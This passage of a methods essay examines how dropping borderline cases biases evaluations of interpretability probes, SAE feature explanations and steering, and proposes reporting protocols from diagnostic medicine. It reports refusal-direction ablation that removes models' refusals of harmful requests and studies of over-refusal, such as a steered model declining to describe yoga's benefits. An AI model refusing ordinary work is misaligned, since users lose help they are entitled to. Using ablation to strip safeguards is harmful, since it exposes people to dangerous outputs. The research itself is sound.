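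A researcher who drops the partly known names will choose feature A. If they hold out half of the remaining names, feature A will win again with about the same score, because the held-out half has no partly known names either. But feature B is much better at detecting whether the model knows anything at all about a name. (If the aim is to detect only well-known names, A is the right choice, and the partly known names belong with the unknown ones.)

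Searching more features makes this worse. The researcher is more likely to find one that fits the clearest examples at both ends almost perfectly, but the score doesn't measure whether it behaves sensibly on the borderline cases between them. The top-scoring feature may score just a few hundredths higher than a more useful one.

Choosing more features gives some protection, because a classifier can combine them. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) ranked 131,072 features by how much each pushes the model from the correct answer towards a wrong one. They kept the top 100 and trained a classifier on them to detect hallucinations. They also tested it on questions from a second dataset, which is a stronger check than a held-out split of the first. But every answer had to be either factual or hallucinated, so these results can't show how the features respond to partly right answers.

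### Explaining features from their strongest activations

Once researchers have a feature, they need to explain what it represents. SAEs can have millions of features, so a language model usually writes the explanations. It reads texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. Researchers often show it only the texts with the strongest activations, which leaves out a different kind of borderline case, texts that activate the feature moderately.

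The danger of explaining features from their clearest examples was known before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. The top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different concept for the same neuron.

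Bills and colleagues automated the procedure in 2023 by having GPT-4 explain neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they scored each explanation. GPT-4 read the explanation and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token of a text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Researchers who use this method usually score explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Paulo and colleagues note that this mixture introduces bias but gives less noisy scores from a small number of texts, which is useful because the method is too expensive to run on hundreds of texts per feature.

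Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts. The 100 strongest activations are on mentions of golden retrievers, and the other 900 are on other pets. The explanation "golden retrievers" will look perfect in a test that compares the top 100 texts with random ones. If the test instead samples equally from all 1,000 and adds the same number of texts that don't activate the feature, accuracy falls to about 55%, because the explanation misses 90% of the active texts.

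The explanation "animals" is instead too broad. It covers every text that activates the feature, but also texts about wild animals that don't activate it. Few random texts mention wild animals, so a test that uses random texts as negatives will hardly penalise this explanation. A good test needs texts that activate the feature weakly, as well as texts that don't activate it but resemble those that do.

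Researchers who ask people to rate explanations face the same problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that raters who see only the strongest activations can't judge whether a description fits the weaker ones, or whether other texts that fit the description activate the neuron. It recommends measuring the correlation between explanation and activation over all inputs. Some other methods include intermediate activations but count them as no activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a common rule that sets activations above a chosen percentile to 1 and all others to 0.

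### Sampling weak activations too

Paulo and colleagues measured what explanations miss when they are based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. For each of more than 500 features, they sorted the activating texts into ten equal groups by strength. A language model then explained the feature from 40 texts, taken either from the top or from the whole range. To score an explanation, a second model used it to decide which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of these texts did not activate it, and the other half consisted of ten from each strength group.

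Explanations written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly were less accurate on average than explanations written from examples across the whole range of activations. The first kind were better at rejecting texts where the feature was inactive but missed more of the texts where it was active. Both kinds became less accurate as activations got weaker, but the first kind did so faster. Paulo and colleagues note that scoring only the strongest activations would have hidden this difference.

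When examples were sampled from the whole activation range, some of the explanations became too broad to be useful. The strongest activations may be the best guide to a feature's central meaning, even if they are a poor guide to everything that activates it. Any one feature is also inactive on far more texts than it is active on, so an explanation that correctly rules out the inactive ones has an advantage. A researcher who wants to use the feature as a monitor would need to know both how often the explanation wrongly predicts activation and how often it misses it.

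Papers still differ in how they choose examples. *DECODE* (2026) divides each feature's activations into four levels of strength and takes five examples from each level. *ScopeSAE* (2026) removes features that fail an activation threshold or occur in too few contexts, then has GPT-4o score the rest from their top-activating texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. An explanation passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five, so it could pass even if only one of the first five activates the feature, and only weakly.

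The choice of examples can also change which features look easiest to explain. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

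An ICC near 1 means that a feature's score varies little between runs compared with how much scores differ between features. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score on one run barely predicts its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| Scoring method | New random draw of examples | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|
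| Predict the activation at each token | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Decide which texts activate the feature | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Decide whether the right tokens are marked | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Check that strong activations fit one concept | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

For three of the four methods, rewording the explanation had little effect on the ranking of features, but drawing new examples changed it almost completely. The top ten features from two different draws overlapped no more than chance would predict, which with 250 features is less than one shared feature on average. The average score over all features can still stay steady, which makes the problem easy to miss. A low ICC could partly mean that the features are about equally easy to explain, but then a list of the "most interpretable" ones would also mean little.

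van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. They also ask researchers to report how many activating examples they used and how they selected them. Both pieces of information are needed, because an evaluation that always samples the strongest activations could give the same score every time and still miss an explanation's failures on weaker ones.

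## Steering and ablation tested on clear-cut cases

In a steering experiment, researchers compute a direction from one set of examples, then add it or remove it (ablation) while the model processes a second set. Borderline cases can be missing from either set.

If borderline cases are missing only from the examples used to find a direction, the direction may still work well. In the Trilemma study, a direction learned from true and false statements alone influenced models' output about as strongly as one learned from three classes. If borderline cases are missing from the test examples, the measured effect applies only to clear inputs. For example, if adding a direction makes a model refuse 95 of 100 harmless requests it used to answer, we still don't know how the direction affects a request that the model already refuses four times in ten.

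### Choosing test prompts by the model's own behaviour

Researchers often test whether an intervention stops refusals by using only requests that the model already refuses. This is selection on the outcome, because they choose the prompts by the behaviour that the intervention is supposed to change.

Testing an intervention only on requests the model has already refused can make it appear to work when it does nothing. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 requests with probability 0.7. A researcher samples one answer to each and keeps the 70 or so requests that the model refused, so the refusal rate before the intervention is 100%. When the researcher samples new answers, the rate will fall to about 70% even if the intervention has no effect. Sampling a fresh set of unsteered answers as the baseline, after choosing the prompts, solves this problem. So does greedy decoding, where the model always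 picks the most likely token and so gives the same answer every time.

Choosing test prompts by how the model originally responded also lets the measured result change in only one direction. If the model refused every prompt before the intervention, the refusal rate can only fall or stay the same, so the test can't show whether the intervention also makes the model refuse some requests it used to answer.

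### Small and large pushes

Leaving out borderline cases can make a steering effect look too small as well as too large. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about −3.9 when p is 0.02. Suppose an intervention adds the same amount to the logit of refusal for every request.

| Refusal probability before | After adding 2 logits | Change | After adding 6 logits | Change |
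|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | +0.11 | 0.89 | +0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 | 0.998 | +0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.997 | +0.02 | above 0.999 | +0.02 |

A push of 2 logits changes the borderline request most, so testing only clear cases would understate what the intervention can do. With a push of 6 logits, the clearly harmless request changes most, because the borderline request's probability starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5.

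Tests on clear cases can also hide how the model's response changes with steering strength. Strong enough steering makes the model refuse nearly everything, whether refusal starts abruptly or rises gradually. Very strong steering may also have effects that the model's ordinary activations do not, as Che and Li found when they set an entity feature to values within its natural range.

Responses to steering often don't follow a simple curve. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects the assumption that the response is proportional to steering strength, and warns that comparisons of slopes become unreliable when a response reaches its ceiling. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns among five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the model's output collapsed. For eagerness to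 use tools, intermediate strengths worsened performance, and higher ones produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user but did not replace it with another action. How well a probe fitted the trait did not predict which pattern appeared.

### The refusal direction

The best-known steering result of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one direction. The harmful instructions were blatant, such as a request for a data-destroying virus, and the harmless ones were everyday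 tasks, such as describing two benefits of going to college.

Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test data by the model's behaviour. They estimated the log-odds of refusal from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, then dropped harmful instructions with log-odds below 0 and harmless ones with log-odds above 0. This removed harmful instructions that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. It did not remove a band of cases in the middle, since a harmful instruction with a refusal probability of 0.55 would pass.

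If the data include no harmful requests that the model answers and no harmless ones that it refuses, harmfulness and refusal always occur together, so we can't tell from the data which of them the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might stand for "harm" or "danger". The requests they dropped are the kind that could help settle the question.

The main ablation test used all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and the test of adding the direction used 100 randomly chosen harmless instructions, so the filter does not explain the main result. But both sets consist of clear-cut cases. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones.

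Removing the direction had one side effect on material closer to the boundary. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed in most models, but accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes categories such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

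### Reasoning models and requests with mixed outcomes

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the ablation experiment on four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They took 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, including some near the boundary between harmful and harmless. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), with about 0.5 for a hedged answer that gave limited help.

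To compute one of their directions, they used only prompts for which at least 80% of the 25 answers scored below 0.2 or at least 80% scored above 0.8. This rule excludes requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. It also excludes requests that consistently get a hedged answer, because those answers score near 0.5.

Even so, some mixed prompts could pass. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused, so 25 answers from five chains give little more information than five independent samples. If half of a prompt's possible chains lead to refusal, the chance that at least four of five sampled chains agree is 37.5%.

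For a second direction, Yamaguchi and colleagues filtered individual chains instead of prompts. They kept a chain if all five of its answers scored below 0.2 or all five scored above 0.8. The prompt filter excludes a prompt with three chains that always lead to refusal and two that always lead to compliance, but the chain filter keeps all five chains. The second direction can therefore be based partly on mixed prompts, although each chain used is clear-cut.

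They tested both directions on a full held-out set of 487 prompts and on a subset of 24 that all four models always refused. The first three columns of results below show the share of the full set that each model refused. The last two show the mean compliance score on the 24 prompts after ablation.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after, prompt direction | Refused after, chain direction | Score on 24 prompts, prompt direction | Score on 24 prompts, chain direction |
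|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On the full set, refusals nearly disappear. On the 24 prompts, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B score only 0.50 to 0.60. Their scores vary almost as much as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, so most answers must be near 0 or 1, with few hedged answers in between. In this case, testing on the most consistently refused prompts makes the intervention look weaker.

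The two sets of figures use different measures, so the gap between them is not the size of a selection effect. For the full set, Yamaguchi and colleagues appear to count a prompt as refused if its mean score is below 0.4, so a prompt that the model still refuses half the time could count as answered. Some models also answered many of the full set's prompts before any intervention (about 61% for the DeepSeek Llama model).

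Unfinished outputs also complicate the comparison, because they count as 0. With the prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its outputs on the 24 prompts, often because it got stuck in a loop or wrote gibberish. The outputs it did finish therefore averaged about 0.94, so the low score mostly reflects damage to the model rather than resistance to the intervention. Removing the chain direction also typically lowered scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests by a relative 5% to 30%. The results may be slightly inflated, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used a small part of the held-out set to choose the layer for each direction.

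Neither test isolates the prompts with mixed outcomes, but another experiment in the same paper does. To find out when a model decides whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, then regenerated the rest of the chain from successive points. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence of the chain often settled the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became fixed more gradually. This difference would not have shown up on requests that a model always refuses.

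### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models sometimes refuse harmless tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the text sounds dangerous. This mismatch, called over-refusal, is one of the two that Arditi and colleagues' filter removed.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the refusal of harmless requests with the refusal of harmful ones, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper computed two difference-in-means directions, both starting from harmless requests that the model answered. The first runs to harmful requests that it refused, and the second runs to harmless requests that it refused. At one of the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.41, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Removing the first direction would therefore remove only about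 17% (0.41²) of the second one's squared length.

Even so, removing it had a considerable effect on both kinds of refusal.

| Intervention | Refused harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Remove the harmful-refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Adjust activations separately for each task | 0% | 30% |

Removing the single direction reduced mistaken refusals by 30 points and correct ones by 45. The two rates started at different levels, so logits give a fairer comparison, but the result is similar. The logit fell by 1.3 for harmless requests and 2.0 for harmful ones. A developer who removed the direction to make a model less overcautious would eliminate more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

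Maskey and colleagues attribute this to where the mistaken refusals lie in activation space. Requests for translation form one cluster and requests for sentiment analysis another. The harmless requests that the model refuses lie inside these clusters, close to the ones it answers. The direction from answered to refused requests differs between tasks, so on this account there is no single over-refusal direction to remove.

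The evidence for that is still thin. The main dataset has only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. Maskey and colleagues ran each steering experiment once, and the steering results come from Llama, though similar task clusters appear in two other small models. Their probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the earliest layers, but they caution that it may have detected differences in wording, because the prompts came from different datasets. The steering result is more convincing because the same intervention affected the two kinds of refusal differently.

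### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. A researcher gets the two groups of answers by asking a model the same questions under two system prompts, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite. The researcher usually has a judge model score the answers and drops those that don't follow their system prompt.

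The filters differ in what they remove. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a single cutoff of 50 on a 100-point trait scale. Answers to the prompt that calls for the trait must score above it, and answers to the opposite prompt must score below it. Answers that score 45 and 55 can both stay, so this filter doesn't leave out the middle of the scale. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, keep answers that score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

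In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead sorted answers by whether the model was fully, somewhat or not at all playing a role. They kept partial role play in the data by computing separate vectors for the first two groups. But their main direction, from role play to the model's default assistant character, leaves it out: they subtracted the average of only the full role vectors from the mean activation of ordinary assistant answers.

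Lu and colleagues then tested this direction on intermediate cases, using 50 roles, such as lawyer, that unsteered models usually play while still identifying themselves as an AI. Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt the role completely, and steering further away gave them a mystical or theatrical style. The researchers could have missed the first effect if they had tested only strong steering. Their experiment also shows that a direction computed from two extremes can influence behavior in cases between them.

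A filter can also leave no examples to compare. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed vectors for 53 traits in two models, but GPT-OSS-20B refused to write any "evil" answers. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did produce the trait in the original, so the examples were missing because the model refused to write them, not because it lacked an "evil" direction.

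Zeng and colleagues also found that steering barely strengthens traits that a model already shows strongly. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful, started at 70 or more out of 100. On average they gained only 3.8 points in one model and 2.4 in the other. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. Zeng and colleagues steered only towards the traits, so the small gains don't show how much the same vectors could weaken the traits.

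Side effects are easier to see on tasks without a single correct answer. Wu and Henriksson steered three models towards and away from seven traits while the models answered school exam questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering Qwen3-4B towards the traits changed its scores by an average of 0.26 on English questions but only 0.07 on science questions. Steering towards "factual" and "serious" also made that model's answers worse. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no statistically significant changes.

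Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar decline in output quality across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased the steering strength, the target trait first became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 80 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead.

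### Examples that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide examples on which steering does the opposite of what the researcher intended. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such reversals in 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. One answer to each question fits the target behaviour and the other does not. For each question they computed

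m = logit of the fitting answer − logit of the other answer

at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that steering moves the model towards the behaviour, and a negative slope means that it moves the model away. Using logits reduces the problem in the earlier table, where the same push changed probabilities by different amounts depending on where they started.

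If 60 examples have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average slope is 0.8. The steering vector therefore looks effective, even though it moves 40% of the examples the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that almost half of the examples moved the wrong way on several datasets.

Some of the variation in how well steering worked came from the format of the questions. The fitting answer was randomly assigned to A or B, and to "Yes" or "No" where possible, so neither label should have been associated with the behaviour in the training data. Steering still worked better when the fitting answer had a particular label, and the favoured label differed between datasets. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

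These reversals occurred on questions with two opposed answers, so they do not require borderline examples. Readers could not have seen them if Tan and colleagues had published only averages. A researcher could test whether reversals are more common when a model is undecided by plotting each example's slope against its value of m before steering.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat to investigate why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others. Each training example has two answers, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector relative to the spread within each group. Braun suggests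 that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

Bas and Novak, however, found almost no correlation between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured the difference between the groups without dividing it by the spread within them, and they judged success by the average trait score in written answers rather than by the effect on each multiple-choice question. Researchers who want to use Braun's measure to predict reliability also need to know how the examples were filtered, because leaving out borderline examples inflates the measure.

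*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different predictor, based on how accessible a concept is to the model's output. Across 24 families of two-way concepts, its correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The predictor may help researchers choose which concepts to steer, but the largest effect for a whole family of concepts can't be used to identify which individual examples steering will move the wrong way.

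## Evaluation protocols that keep borderline cases

Researchers often still have the items they excluded, so they can fix much of the problem without collecting new data. The easiest step is to publish the exclusion rule, the number of items it removed at each stage, and a few examples of those items. Readers can then see what kind of case is missing and use the counts to bound the AUROC on the full dataset.

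### Counting what the rule removed

Medicine has a checklist for this kind of reporting in studies of medical tests, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists the current 30 items. Researchers should report who was eligible, how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other conditions the rest had. They should also include a flow diagram that counts the patients at each stage.

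For a probe, the diagram might start with 4,000 sampled texts and show 1,300 removed for middling ratings, 250 because the rater was unsure and 900 to balance the classes, leaving 1,550 for the test. McKenzie and colleagues published their rule and two of the texts it removed. With counts like these, readers could also have seen how many texts were removed by the rule and how many by balancing.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items for medical tests that use AI, including some about how researchers put their datasets together.

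Checklists have had only a modest effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of 1.4 more checklist items after the first version of STARD came out in 2003. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies in one radiology journal, and fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results. A flow diagram also can't show cases that nobody wrote, such as the lukewarm film reviews that a template never produces.

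### Testing on all items, band by band

A team that prefers to train on clear cases can still test on all cases. Studies of other classifiers suggest that moderate filtering of training data does little harm. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators labelled each tissue image. Leaving out the images on which only four or five of them agreed worked about as well as training on all the images, but training only on the unanimous ones worked less well.

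Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, filtered both training and test data for a system that detects pedestrians in street scenes. They scored how ambiguous each figure was from the answers annotators would give to the question of whether it is a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − γ · 2·|yes/(yes + no) − 1/2|

Here γ is the share of annotators who give a definite answer. If six say yes, two say no and two can't tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. (The researchers used a model to estimate these answers, because the dataset had only one label per figure.)

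Removing the most ambiguous figures from the training data made the detector more precise but slightly lowered its recall. It did worse on heavily hidden pedestrians because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of them. Removing ambiguous figures from the test data improved every metric, whichever training data the detector had used. Schwirten and colleagues suggest that developers can save money by ignoring ambiguous data in both sets. That is reasonable for training, but the test data should include half-hidden pedestrians because a car still has to avoid them.

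To report results by band, a researcher divides the grading scale into bands and gives the share of test items the probe flags in each. A good probe flags few items at the bottom, most at the top, and a steadily rising share in between. The middle bands need enough items to estimate these shares reliably. If the probe flags 30 of the 50 items in a band, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 46% and 74%.

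In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) designed a dataset to include borderline cases. Five people judged whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. They were unanimous on 43%, split four to one on 29%, and split three to two on 28%. For their experiments, the researchers drew equal numbers of tweets from each level of agreement and found that the choice of level strongly affected classifiers' performance. They recommend including more ambiguous cases in future datasets, especially in test sets.

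A related plot shows AUROC against the width of the excluded band. The researcher computes AUROC on all items, then recomputes it after removing wider and wider bands around the boundary. For the good probe in the normal model, the curve would climb from 0.88 with nothing removed to 0.999 with the middle 80% removed. Two teams with different exclusion rules can use this plot to compare their probes at the same width.

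This plot requires a grade for every item, and widening the gap leaves fewer items for computing AUROC. A flat curve can mean either that the probe handles borderline cases well or that the dataset contained hardly any, so the plot should include the number of items remaining at each gap width.

### Grades and votes as labels

Researchers who have ratings can use them as labels instead of splitting them into two classes. They can also use the share of annotators who said yes, or the share of sampled answers in which the model refused. Preacher notes that even in an extreme-groups study, a correlation that keeps the differences within each group has more statistical power than a comparison of two group means.

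Rank correlation and calibration both suit such labels. Rank correlation measures whether the probe puts items in the same order as the grades do. Calibration measures whether its outputs match the share of annotators who voted yes. For example, when the probe gives comments a score of about 0.7, about 70% of annotators should have voted yes on them. A probe can have perfect rank correlation but poor calibration if all its outputs are too low.

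McKenzie and colleagues plotted their probes' outputs against GPT-4o's average stakes rating and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes. But their test sets had no texts rated 4 to 7. A middling average in that plot must come from a mixture of high-rated and low-rated texts, so the plot can't show how the probes score a text of middling stakes.

Votes from a few people make noisy labels. With five annotators, the share who say yes has a standard error of up to 0.22. Noise of this kind lowers the ordinary correlation between labels and scores to

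observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the labels' variance that reflects real differences between items. If reliability is 0.64, even a perfect probe reaches only 0.8. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) suggests collecting extra annotations for the items with low agreement, then training and testing models on the whole distribution of labels.

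Graded labels don't remove the effect of selection, since a test set with many extreme items raises rank correlation as well as AUROC. An average of 0.5 may mean that all the annotators rated the item near the middle, or that half rated it near 0 and half near 1, so the individual ratings are worth publishing too.

### A third row for unclear results

A medical scan sometimes comes out too blurred to read. The usual 2×2 table, which crosses positive and negative results with sick and healthy patients, has no place for such a scan, so many studies drop it. A 3×2 table gives unreadable results a row of their own. The same table works for a probe that can abstain, like those that use conformal prediction. This made-up probe judged 100 true and 100 false statements:

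| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers "true" | 76 | 4 |
| Probe abstains | 20 | 20 |
| Probe answers "false" | 4 | 76 |

Without the middle row, the probe correctly classifies 95% of true statements (76 of 80). The "intention to diagnose" approach counts every abstention as an error, which lowers the figure to 76% (76 of 100). If the probe had to classify the 20 statements it abstained on and got half of them right, the figure would be 86%.

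*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013) compared two ways of handling unreadable CT scans of the heart's arteries: leaving them out and counting them as errors. Of 120 eligible studies, 26 gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both ways, with 2,298 patients between them. Counting unreadable scans as errors lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and AUROC from 0.99 to 0.93. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies and found that specificity fell from 87.4% to 76.2%.

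Ma and colleagues nevertheless object to counting unreadable scans as errors. Dropping these scans does not bias sensitivity or specificity if, within both the sick and the healthy group, scans become unreadable for reasons unrelated to what the test would have found. In that case, counting them as errors makes the test look worse than it is. In their simulation of a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where 10% of results were missing at random, this approach underestimated both figures by about an eighth.

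Their assumption may hold for a scan that failed because of a technical fault, but it doesn't hold for a probe that abstains on statements with scores near the middle. The probe would get those statements wrong most often, so excluding them overstates its accuracy, while counting them all as errors understates it. Publishing both figures is sensible. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* does this for ChatGPT's judgements of 300 ovarian and similar masses. Its main analysis counts inconclusive answers as errors, and a second one excludes them.

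Often the label, rather than the probe's output, is unclear. The table then needs an extra column for items that raters couldn't classify. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a 3×3 table when both the test and the reference standard can be indeterminate.

### Thresholds for the traffic a monitor will see

To set a threshold, a team should sample harmless items at random from the expected traffic and keep all of them. A low target for the false-positive rate, such as 1%, requires a large sample. With 1,000 harmless requests, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Somebody should also read the highest-scoring requests, because a random sample of traffic may include a few harmful ones, which would push the threshold too high.

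A test set built for research rarely has the same mix of cases as real traffic. If the team knows the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless request, it can reweight them:

overall rate = Σ (share of harmless traffic of kind k) × (false-positive rate for kind k)

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common harmful requests are. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, a study can't measure this share directly if the researchers chose the ratio of positives to negatives themselves, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they balanced their test sets. If a fraction π of requests is harmful, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then

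share of alarms that are correct = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Reweighted results are only as accurate as the estimated mix of requests, and the real mix can change when a service attracts new users or when attackers learn what the monitor misses. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of request that is absent from the test data, because there is no measured rate to reweight.

### Limits when the labels are missing

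Sometimes a study reports how many items it dropped, but nobody has labels for them. Readers can still work out the lowest and highest possible accuracy. If a share c of the items is clear and the probe's accuracy on those is A, then

c·A ≤ overall accuracy ≤ c·A + (1 − c)

If a probe is 95% accurate on the 60% of items that are clear, its accuracy on all items is between 57% and 97%. It is 57% if the probe gets every excluded item wrong and 97% if it gets them all right. If the probe does no worse than guessing on the excluded items, the lower limit rises to 77%.

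Labeling a small random sample of the missing items narrows these wide limits considerably. Suppose researchers label 100 such items and the probe classifies 60 correctly. Its overall accuracy is then about 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 81%, give or take 4 points. This method fails for items with no correct label, such as "Tomatoes are vegetables", which can't be scored until someone specifies the context.

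### Steering across the whole range

For steering, the baseline probability of the behaviour plays the role of a grade. The researcher starts with prompts ranging from ones the model almost never refuses to ones it almost always refuses, and samples perhaps 20 unsteered answers to each. The researcher uses ten of these to sort the prompts into bands by refusal rate and the other ten to measure the baseline, so that prompts that landed in a band by luck don't create a false effect. The researcher then samples ten steered answers to each prompt and plots the change in refusal rate against the baseline, in both probability and logits.

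The plot shows whether the intervention works on undecided prompts, and whether it moves some of them the wrong way. Looking at logits as well helps to separate a weak effect from one that had no room to grow. But logits become infinite at rates of 0 and 1, so researchers usually add half an answer to each count:

logit ≈ log((refusals + ½) / (other answers + ½))

With ten answers, this value can only range from −3.0 to 3.0, so the plot can't show a change of more than about 6 logits. A difference between the bands may also come from topic rather than the baseline, for example if the undecided prompts mostly concern drugs and the clear ones mostly concern weapons.

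### Correcting a published figure

When authors haven't released the excluded items, a reader can use the normal model to estimate what the probe would have scored on the full data. Under that model, an AUROC of 0.97 on the top and bottom 30% of examples implies an AUROC of 0.88 on all of them. Statisticians call the underlying problem range restriction.

This estimate requires a straight-line relationship, equal noise, grades that follow a bell curve, and a known share of the population in each group. If any of these requirements isn't met, the estimate can be seriously wrong. For example, the correction returns a perfect correlation for the step-like and non-monotonic probes described earlier, because their scores match the grade exactly at the two ends.

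The corrected figure also depends on how the grades are distributed. If half of all examples had a grade of exactly 1 and the other half exactly −1, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.97 on the full data instead of 0.88. When the published AUROC is close to 1, tiny differences in it produce large differences in the corrected figure. A corrected figure can serve as a warning, but it doesn't replace running the probe on the missing items.

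### Choosing a protocol for each kind of case

The right protocol depends on why an item is unclear.

| Why the item is unclear | What to record | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a middling amount of the property | A rating on a scale | Results by band, rank correlation |
| People hold different views of it | Each person's label | Share of votes, and a score under each labelling |
| The sentence has two meanings | A label for each meaning | A separate test of each rewritten version |
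| It has an answer, but the label is doubtful | A specialist's label or later evidence | Limits on accuracy until the better label arrives |
| The model lacks the information | How often the model answers correctly | A separate row |
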